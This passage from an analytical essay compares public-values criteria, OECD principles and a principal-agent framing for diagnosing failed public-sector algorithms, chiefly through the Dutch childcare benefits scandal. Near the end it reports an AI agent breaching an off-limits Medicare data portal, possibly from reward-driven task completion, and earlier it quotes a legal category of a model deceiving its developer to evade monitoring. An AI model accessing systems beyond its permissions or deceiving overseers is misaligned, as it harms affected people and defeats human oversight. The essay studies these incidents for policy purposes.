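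However, coders can agree closely on a classification that isn't useful. In 2025, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues allow only one main failure per incident, the one most directly involved in the harm, so they classified the case as an unreliable system. They also recorded that the procedure didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before an armed response, and attribute the severity of the incident to that procedure. Such a rule makes it easier for coders to agree, but a head teacher who read only the main classification might buy a better detector without changing the procedure.

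Coders would agree even more often if the only categories were "harm" and "no harm". Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether categories for AI incidents can cover every incident without overlapping or becoming too coarse to be informative.

Coders also need to agree on what counts as one case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It is unclear exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because some accused families lost their children to foster care. An editor could record one incident or a separate one for every family. The choice would also affect a diagnosis under Bozeman's criteria. An analyst who treats Robodebt as a single case may find a threat to subsistence, while one who goes through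 it person by person will find a threat to some victims and not to others. They would appear to disagree about the criterion, although they differed only in what they counted as a case.

Some disagreement arises because facts are missing, and a coding scheme can record that uncertainty. One scheme in the AI Incident Database lets coders mark a cause as "known" or "potential". With that option, two analysts of the sterile seeds patent could both have entered benefit hoarding as "potential", instead of one entering it as a failure and the other leaving it out.

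These results apply to incident taxonomies and cannot simply carry over to Bozeman's criteria or to principle lists, which use different categories. To get comparable figures, researchers could give several coders the same case files and one of the tools. They could also run the test in stages, with new coders each time, who receive first only the names of the criteria, then full definitions, then definitions with thresholds. That would help to separate the four complaints:

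| Complaint | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The terms have several meanings | Agreement rises once coders have definitions |
| The criteria have no thresholds | Agreement rises again once they have thresholds |
| People contest how the criteria apply | Agreement stays low even with both |
| No finding could refute a diagnosis | Coders find failures even in cases where nothing went wrong |

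For the last row, the files would have to include some uneventful cases, such as a benefits office that paid everyone the right amount on time.

### A threshold for benefit hoarding

A threshold is easy to write. For benefit hoarding, the distribution test could become: "A group receives less than half the share of places it would receive if the programme went by need." Anyone who applies this rule to the same figures will get the same answer.

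The health software that used cost to measure need is a good trial, because Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a better measure in more than one way:

| How they estimated need | Black patients' share, by cost | Their share, by need | First share as a percentage of the second | Below half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black patients | 17.7% | 46.5% | 38% | Yes |
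| New models, one predicting cost and one predicting chronic illness | 14.1% | 26.7% | 53% | No |

The same hospital's data meet the test in one row but not in the other. The threshold settles how much is too much, but now there is a dispute about how to measure need. That may still be progress, because doctors and statisticians can investigate how to measure need, whereas the earlier question was partly a matter of taste.

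But under this rule, a hospital at 49 per cent would fail and one at 51 per cent would pass, although their patients could hardly tell the difference. A manager who knew the rule could also adjust the software until it reached 51. Nor could the rule warn of a failure in advance. When Bozeman and Sarewitz diagnosed hoarding, nobody had sold any sterile seeds, so there were no shares to compare. An analyst with only the rule would have had nothing to report until farmers had lost access to seed.

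New York legislators faced a similar choice with the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they are meant for catastrophes, and Michigan's more than 20,000 false fraud findings would probably have fallen short of them.

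The final version adopts California's definition, which lists kinds of events instead. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Officials can now act on such a case before anyone is hurt, but they will have to argue about what "materially" means.

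## Do the criteria diagnose better than principle lists?

The criteria and principle lists are both vague, so vagueness alone is not a reason to choose one over the other. Someone examining a suspect deployment needs to know which helps more in diagnosing it.

### The argument, premise by premise

A good diagnostic tool catches real failures, passes sound deployments, names causes, gives different users the same answer and points to a remedy. Supporters of the criteria can claim an advantage on failures, causes and remedies. Their argument would go like this:

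1. One tool diagnoses better than another if it does better on some of the five tests and no worse on the rest.
2. The criteria catch more real failures than principle lists do.
3. The criteria are better at naming causes.
4. The criteria are better at pointing to remedies.
5. The criteria do no worse at passing sound deployments and at getting users to agree.
6. Therefore, the criteria diagnose better.

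The conclusion follows from the premises. The opening premise avoids the question of how much each test matters, but this makes the argument fragile, because a supporter of the criteria has to answer that question if lists do better on even one test. An ombudsman might care most about catching failures, whereas a court might care most about consistency, because it has to treat similar cases alike.

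The claim about agreement is unproven, because nobody has measured how often different users of either tool reach the same answer. The other claims have to be tested on cases. The criteria did better on Indiana's welfare contract and the principle of fairness did better on the American health software, but each case was used to illustrate a particular criterion. Applying both tools in full to a case with many kinds of fault is a fairer test.

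The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is such a case. This comparison uses the most generous version of each tool. The criteria include the later additions to Bozeman's list, and the subsistence criterion covers public bodies as well as markets. The principle list is the full wording of the OECD's.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of being incorrect. Officials then checked the riskiest applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials could see the score but not the reason for it.

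From March 2016 to October 2018, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. The tax authority had also kept details of about 1.4 million people's dual nationality for years after it should have deleted them.

Much of the financial damage came from a repayment rule that had nothing to do with the model. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €10,000 a year. The benefit covered 90 per cent, or €9,000, and she owed the other €1,000, but she could prove paying only €800 of that. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the whole €9,000. A proportionate rule would have allowed her 90 per cent of the €9,800 in costs she could prove, or €8,820, so she would have had to repay only €180.

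The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019. Officials also refused the usual payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) lists the results as serious financial trouble, divorces and children removed from their parents' custody.

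Apart from the model's risk scoring, an anti-fraud team also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents at once because it suspected the agencies that arranged their childcare. It is still unclear how much of the harm began with a risk score.

Several people warned of problems before the scandal broke. In early 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate one group of parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that August. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded, in a report titled *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned a month later.

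### What each tool finds

An analyst who had either tool and access to the files could have found these faults:

| What went wrong | Criteria for public values failure | OECD principles | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents had to repay a whole year's benefit over a small gap in their receipts | Threat to subsistence | Missed, unless the assessor looks beyond the software | The rule itself, before any demand |
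| The model used nationality to score risk | No plain entry | Fairness and non-discrimination | The list of inputs, March 2016 |
| The authority kept dual-nationality records it did not need | No plain entry | Privacy | The database, from 2014 |
| Officials treated honest mistakes as fraud | No plain entry | Accountability; robustness, if the model contributed | A sample of early files |
| Nobody could tell a parent why the model had picked her | Imperfect public information, at a stretch | Transparency | The first file the model picked |
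| Warnings changed little for years | Breakdown in the mechanisms for articulating values | Accountability, in part | The Ombudsman's report, August 2017 |

The list covers more rows, but the rows are not equally important. If the tax authority had removed nationality from the model in 2016 and changed nothing else, officials would have stopped singling out foreign parents through the score, which matters a great deal. But any mother who could not find receipts for €200 would still have owed €9,000. If the authority had instead adopted the proportionate rule, she would have owed €180, but the model would still have sent officials to foreign parents too often.

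In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) makes a similar point about American courts. Journalists found that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Narayanan notes that even without this gap, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime they have not committed.

Narayanan attributes the Dutch scandal to a lack of procedural protections, such as explanations and appeals, but this explains only part of it. Many parents did appeal, and they lost because the Council of State agreed with the tax authority about the law. A clear letter and a prompt hearing would not have helped the mother much if the judge then confirmed that she owed €9,000. The subsistence criterion is better here because it concerns the decision's effect on her household, however fair the procedure.

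The OECD's principles include human rights and the rule of law, so a thorough assessor using them might have examined the repayment rule too. But the principles are for AI systems, and the rule was a reading of a statute. An assessor hired by the tax authority to review its model would have had an easy excuse not to examine the statute.

The criteria's omission of discrimination is harder to excuse. A supporter who replies that discrimination still violates a public value is relying on a list of values instead of the criteria. The supporter could cite equal civil rights, which are among the values Americans endorse most strongly, and the ban on discrimination that opens the Dutch constitution.

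*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) takes that route. It starts from five values of good government and interprets them for AI as transparency, explainability, non-discrimination, implementation capacity and accountability. All but implementation capacity, a state's ability to run the systems it buys, could come from almost any principle list. The typology also explains why looking for a forbidden input is not enough to rule out discrimination. A rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months doesn't mention sex, but it may exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

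The criteria also don't fully cover plain error. Narayanan describes software that scored job applicants from video interviews and gave the same person a much higher score when testers added a bookshelf to the background. This error doesn't by itself threaten anyone's subsistence, and it can occur without any group hoarding the jobs. An analyst could call it a loss of progressive opportunity, but only if it held back people who were already disadvantaged. The OECD's robustness principle easily covers it, provided somebody checks whether the software works. Narayanan notes that companies selling such software advertise their bias audits but have not, as far as he knows, let outsiders test whether their products predict job performance.

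The criteria and principle lists each catch some failures that the other tends to miss, so the Dutch case doesn't support the claim that the criteria catch more.

### Naming the cause

"Threat to subsistence" describes what happened to the Dutch parents but does not explain why it happened. "Unfair" and "opaque" don't explain it either. A few of Bozeman's criteria, such as a short time horizon, do describe causes, which gives his list a small advantage over principle lists.

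Most of the explanation has to come from failure drivers, the features of policies and organisations that produce a failure. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that criminals had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to collect benefits and leave, and politicians demanded tougher checks. The government also expected its anti-fraud work to bring in more than it cost. Both pressures encouraged officials to see a missing receipt as a crime. But Anderson and Taggart added drivers to the criteria later, and an assessor could add them to a principle list just as easily.

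Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, recommend a method that works with either the criteria or a principle list. The analyst maps the chain of decisions in an institution and follows a person through it. The paper cites an American child welfare office whose new model was more accurate than the old way of judging risk. Caseworkers overrode the model more often than the evidence justified, which testing the model alone could not have revealed.

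A map of the Dutch case would include the application, the risk score, the manual check, the stopped payment, the repayment demand, the appeal and the debt collector. At each step, the analyst would ask what happens to a parent who should not have reached it. She loses some time at the manual check and €9,000 at the repayment demand. The map makes the repayment rule hard to overlook, whichever list the analyst started with.

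It also shows that nobody was responsible for the whole chain. Different people built the model and wrote the repayment rule, and the judges who applied the rule did not choose whom to investigate. Nouws attributes part of the harm in such cases to how public bodies organise design, and proposes a "system-level designer" as one remedy. That person could have asked why people faced almost impossible repayment demands because of a score that was often wrong.

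### Pointing to a remedy

The two diagnoses suggest specific remedies, and the Dutch parents needed both. The subsistence diagnosis suggests demanding only what a parent owes and letting her pay in instalments. The fairness diagnosis suggests removing nationality as an input and checking whether other inputs have the same effect.

Agencies may be more willing to adopt the second kind of remedy. In Narayanan's experience, companies and governments have generally been willing to fix a biased algorithm once somebody exposes it. Amazon dropped a tool that favoured men's CVs, and a British police force changed one that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Agencies are more resistant to appeals and explanations because these require staff, and agencies often automate to save on staff. A modest remedy may therefore help more people than a better one if agencies are more likely to adopt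 it.

Neither tool offers much guidance on helping people who have already been harmed. Osoba and colleagues argue that researchers who focus on improving the technology overlook remedies such as redress and compensation. The Dutch government has been trying to compensate parents since 2020, and the effort has been slow, expensive and possibly inaccurate.

Palmen, whose advice the tax authority ignored in 2017, is now the junior minister in charge of the recovery operation. Of the 69,577 parents who had applied by the end of 2025, the government recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the official progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). Recognised victims receive 25 per cent of the amount they lost as damages for financial harm, plus €500 for every half-year that their problems lasted, with a total of at least €30,000.

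For the mother with the €9,000 demand, eight years of trouble would bring €2,250 and €8,000. With the €9,000 itself, that comes to only €19,250, so she would get the minimum. About 60 per cent of recognised parents got the minimum, and the average payment was about €40,400. These payments had reached more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to official answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The budget for the whole operation, which also covers debts, further damages and support for families, is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

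Identifying the victims has been difficult. About 14,740 parents, a third of those recognised, failed a first check and qualified only after a fuller assessment. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims. According to NL Times's summary of the report, the government had assumed that the tax authority stopped these parents' benefits without first sending a letter that let them respond. Officials warned that records of such letters existed, but state secretaries blocked use of the records. The finance ministry replied that nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file.

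If NRC's sources are right, the government again relied on a bad proxy, this time in the parents' favour. It treated a missing letter as a sign of unfair treatment, and often the letter was not missing. Erring on the side of generosity was understandable after such a scandal, and a wrong payment of €30,000 does far less harm than a wrong demand for €9,000. But wrong payments use money and staff that other parents are waiting for. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of the claims for further damages completes about 300 a month, but needs to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

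The scheme still leaves out some harm. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) found that the government had promised to reassess the files of all the children whom the authorities had removed from their homes, but would not do so for now. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, and Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling in parliament on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The subsistence criterion treats the household as the unit, so an analyst using it would at least have counted the children from the start.

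### A deployment that worked

A tool that condemned every deployment would catch every failure, so we should also try both tools on a success. Portugal gives poorer households a discount, called the social tariff, of about a third on their electricity. At first people had to apply, and most of those entitled to the discount did not get it. In 2016 the government made it automatic. The state now checks electricity customers against tax and social security records, and suppliers apply the discount to everyone who qualifies. The number of households receiving it rose from roughly 150,000 to more than 700,000 within the year.

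The system makes official decisions about people without asking them, as the Dutch one did. A suspicious analyst could raise several alarms:

| Entry | Possible alarm | Does it survive a closer look? |
|---|---|---|
| Short time horizon | Cheap electricity gives people less reason to insulate their homes | No, because the state can pay for insulation too |
| False substitute | A discount does not make a damp house healthy | No, because nobody offered it as a replacement for repairs |
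| Imperfect monopoly | Private companies deliver a social benefit | No, because the state decides who qualifies |
| Privacy | The state matches the records of people who never applied | Probably not, because the law allows it and suppliers need to know only who qualifies |
| Fairness | A poor tenant gets nothing if the electricity contract is in her landlord's name | Yes |

An analyst who uses either tool carefully will pass the scheme overall. The fairness principle also shows a real defect, since the tenant falls outside the discount rules. The criteria miss this defect because no group has captured her discount.

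The privacy alarm is the most dangerous one because if an assessor insisted that every household consent before the state looked at its records, people would have to fill in a form again, and many would go without the discount, as they did before 2016. The criteria make this mistake less likely because they focus on whether people receive what the society has promised them. This is a modest point in their favour, but it comes from a single scheme already known to work well.

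### An agent in a Medicare data portal

Both tools will be harder to apply to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, than to the cases so far. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

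The criteria apply fairly well to the delay, which is a case of imperfect public information. An analyst would need to know when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it knew in June, the fault lies in its reporting and a legal deadline would help, but a deadline would have made no difference if poor monitoring kept the company from finding out until September.

A principle list is more useful than the criteria for diagnosing the breach, which plainly violates privacy and security. Neither tool explains why the agent did it. The agent may have interpreted an instruction too broadly, learned in training that finishing a task earns more reward than respecting a barrier, or failed to recognise that the portal was off limits. Each of these causes calls for a different repair.

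Engineers could build a copy of the portal and run the agent on it many times, changing one thing at a time. If a clearer instruction stopped the break-ins, the original wording probably caused them. If the agent acknowledged the barrier in its notes and went around it anyway, the engineers would have to examine its training. Public administration can contribute a rule requiring someone to run such tests and publish the results, but the tests themselves are engineering work.

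### Objectives, information and principals

LaCroix offers a third tool, which covers both institutions and models. It comes from the economics of delegation, in which a "principal" gives a task to an "agent". For example, a homeowner hiring a roofer may not know beforehand whether he is competent, which economists call adverse selection. She can't watch all of his work, which creates moral hazard. And if the roof leaks, she may be unable to prove in court that he caused it, which is a problem of non-verifiability.

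LaCroix applies this to AI by asking whether the system's objective matches the real goal, whether people can see and check what it does, and whose interests count. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others. For example, a roofer may do exactly what the homeowner wants, in full view, and still drop tiles on the neighbour's car.

The three cases look like this:

| | Dutch benefits | Portuguese tariff | Medicare portal |
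|---|---|---|---|
| **Objectives** | Officials treated incorrect applications as signs of fraud | Income records stand in for trouble paying the bill | Unknown; the task may have outweighed the limits |
| **Information** | Neither officials nor parents could see the reason for a score | A household may not know why it does not qualify | The government learned of the breach about three months late |
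| **Principals** | Politicians wanted less fraud, and parents had little influence | Energy companies bear costs so that poorer customers can benefit | Patients had no say in what the agent did |

LaCroix's approach is a better guide to causes than either of the other tools, and it also leads to remedies by matching each kind of problem with institutions that can deal with it. Regulators and liability law can change objectives, audits and incident reports can supply information, and public consultation can widen the set of people whose interests count. The Dutch case needed all of these, whereas OpenAI's late disclosure is mainly an information problem.

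But every cell has an entry, even those for the Portuguese scheme, which works. LaCroix would accept this, since he asks only whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". An analyst still needs a standard for "enough", and public values could supply one.

LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment when the objective is complex. He reasons that if we could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the real goal, we could use that measure to build a better proxy. That may be true of exact measurement, but a diagnosis can often rely on a simple comparison, such as €9,000 against €180.

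For the Medicare breach, the three questions help an investigator decide where to look, but they do not explain why the agent behaved as it did.

### Cases chosen with hindsight

A sceptic can object that hindsight biases all of these comparisons. Before anyone applied either tool, everyone knew that the Dutch scheme had failed and the Portuguese one had succeeded. An analyst who knows the outcome will find a criterion to fit it, and will pick out the one warning that proved right from the many that did not.

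This is a serious objection to the dates in the Dutch table. The all-or-nothing rule was visible, but so were thousands of other rules, and nobody in 2012 had an analyst available to read them all. The dates show when the evidence existed, which is probably earlier than anyone would have noticed it. The objection is weaker against the finding that the criteria have no entry for discrimination, because that finding depends on the wording of the criteria, not on what happened in the Netherlands.

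Hindsight also hides false alarms. Suppose a government runs 1,000 automated systems, of which 50 are failing, and a regulator can choose between two invented tools:

| | Sensitive tool | Cautious tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failing systems it catches | 90% | 60% |
| Share of sound systems it wrongly flags | 20% | 4% |
| Failing systems flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Sound systems flagged, out of 950 | 190 | 38 |
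| Chance that a flagged system is really failing | 19% | 44% |

A researcher who studied only famous scandals would see that the sensitive tool catches 90 per cent of failures and the cautious one 60 per cent, and would recommend the sensitive tool. A regulator with enough staff for 70 investigations a year might do better with the cautious tool, which flags 68 systems and finds 30 failures. Investigating a random 70 of the sensitive tool's 235 flags would be expected to find about 13. She might still prefer the sensitive tool if she could hire more staff, because missing another Robodebt would do far more harm than investigating a sound system. Nobody knows any of these percentages for the criteria or the principle lists.

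Researchers could test this by predicting which systems will fail. They could draw 100 systems at random from the Netherlands' public register of government algorithms, have separate teams assess each one with the criteria, a principle list or LaCroix's three questions, and seal the verdicts. Three years later, other people who had not seen the verdicts would examine court rulings, complaints and a sample of files to determine which systems had failed.

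If only five of the 100 had failed by then, one lucky guess would change a tool's success rate by 20 percentage points, so the researchers would need many more systems or a sample weighted towards risky ones. They would also have to decide what to do if a team found a serious danger on the first day. Withholding the warning for three years would be hard to justify, but if they warned the agency and it repaired the system, a correct prediction would look like a false alarm. They could record the system's state before any repair and have independent reviewers judge whether the warning was justified.
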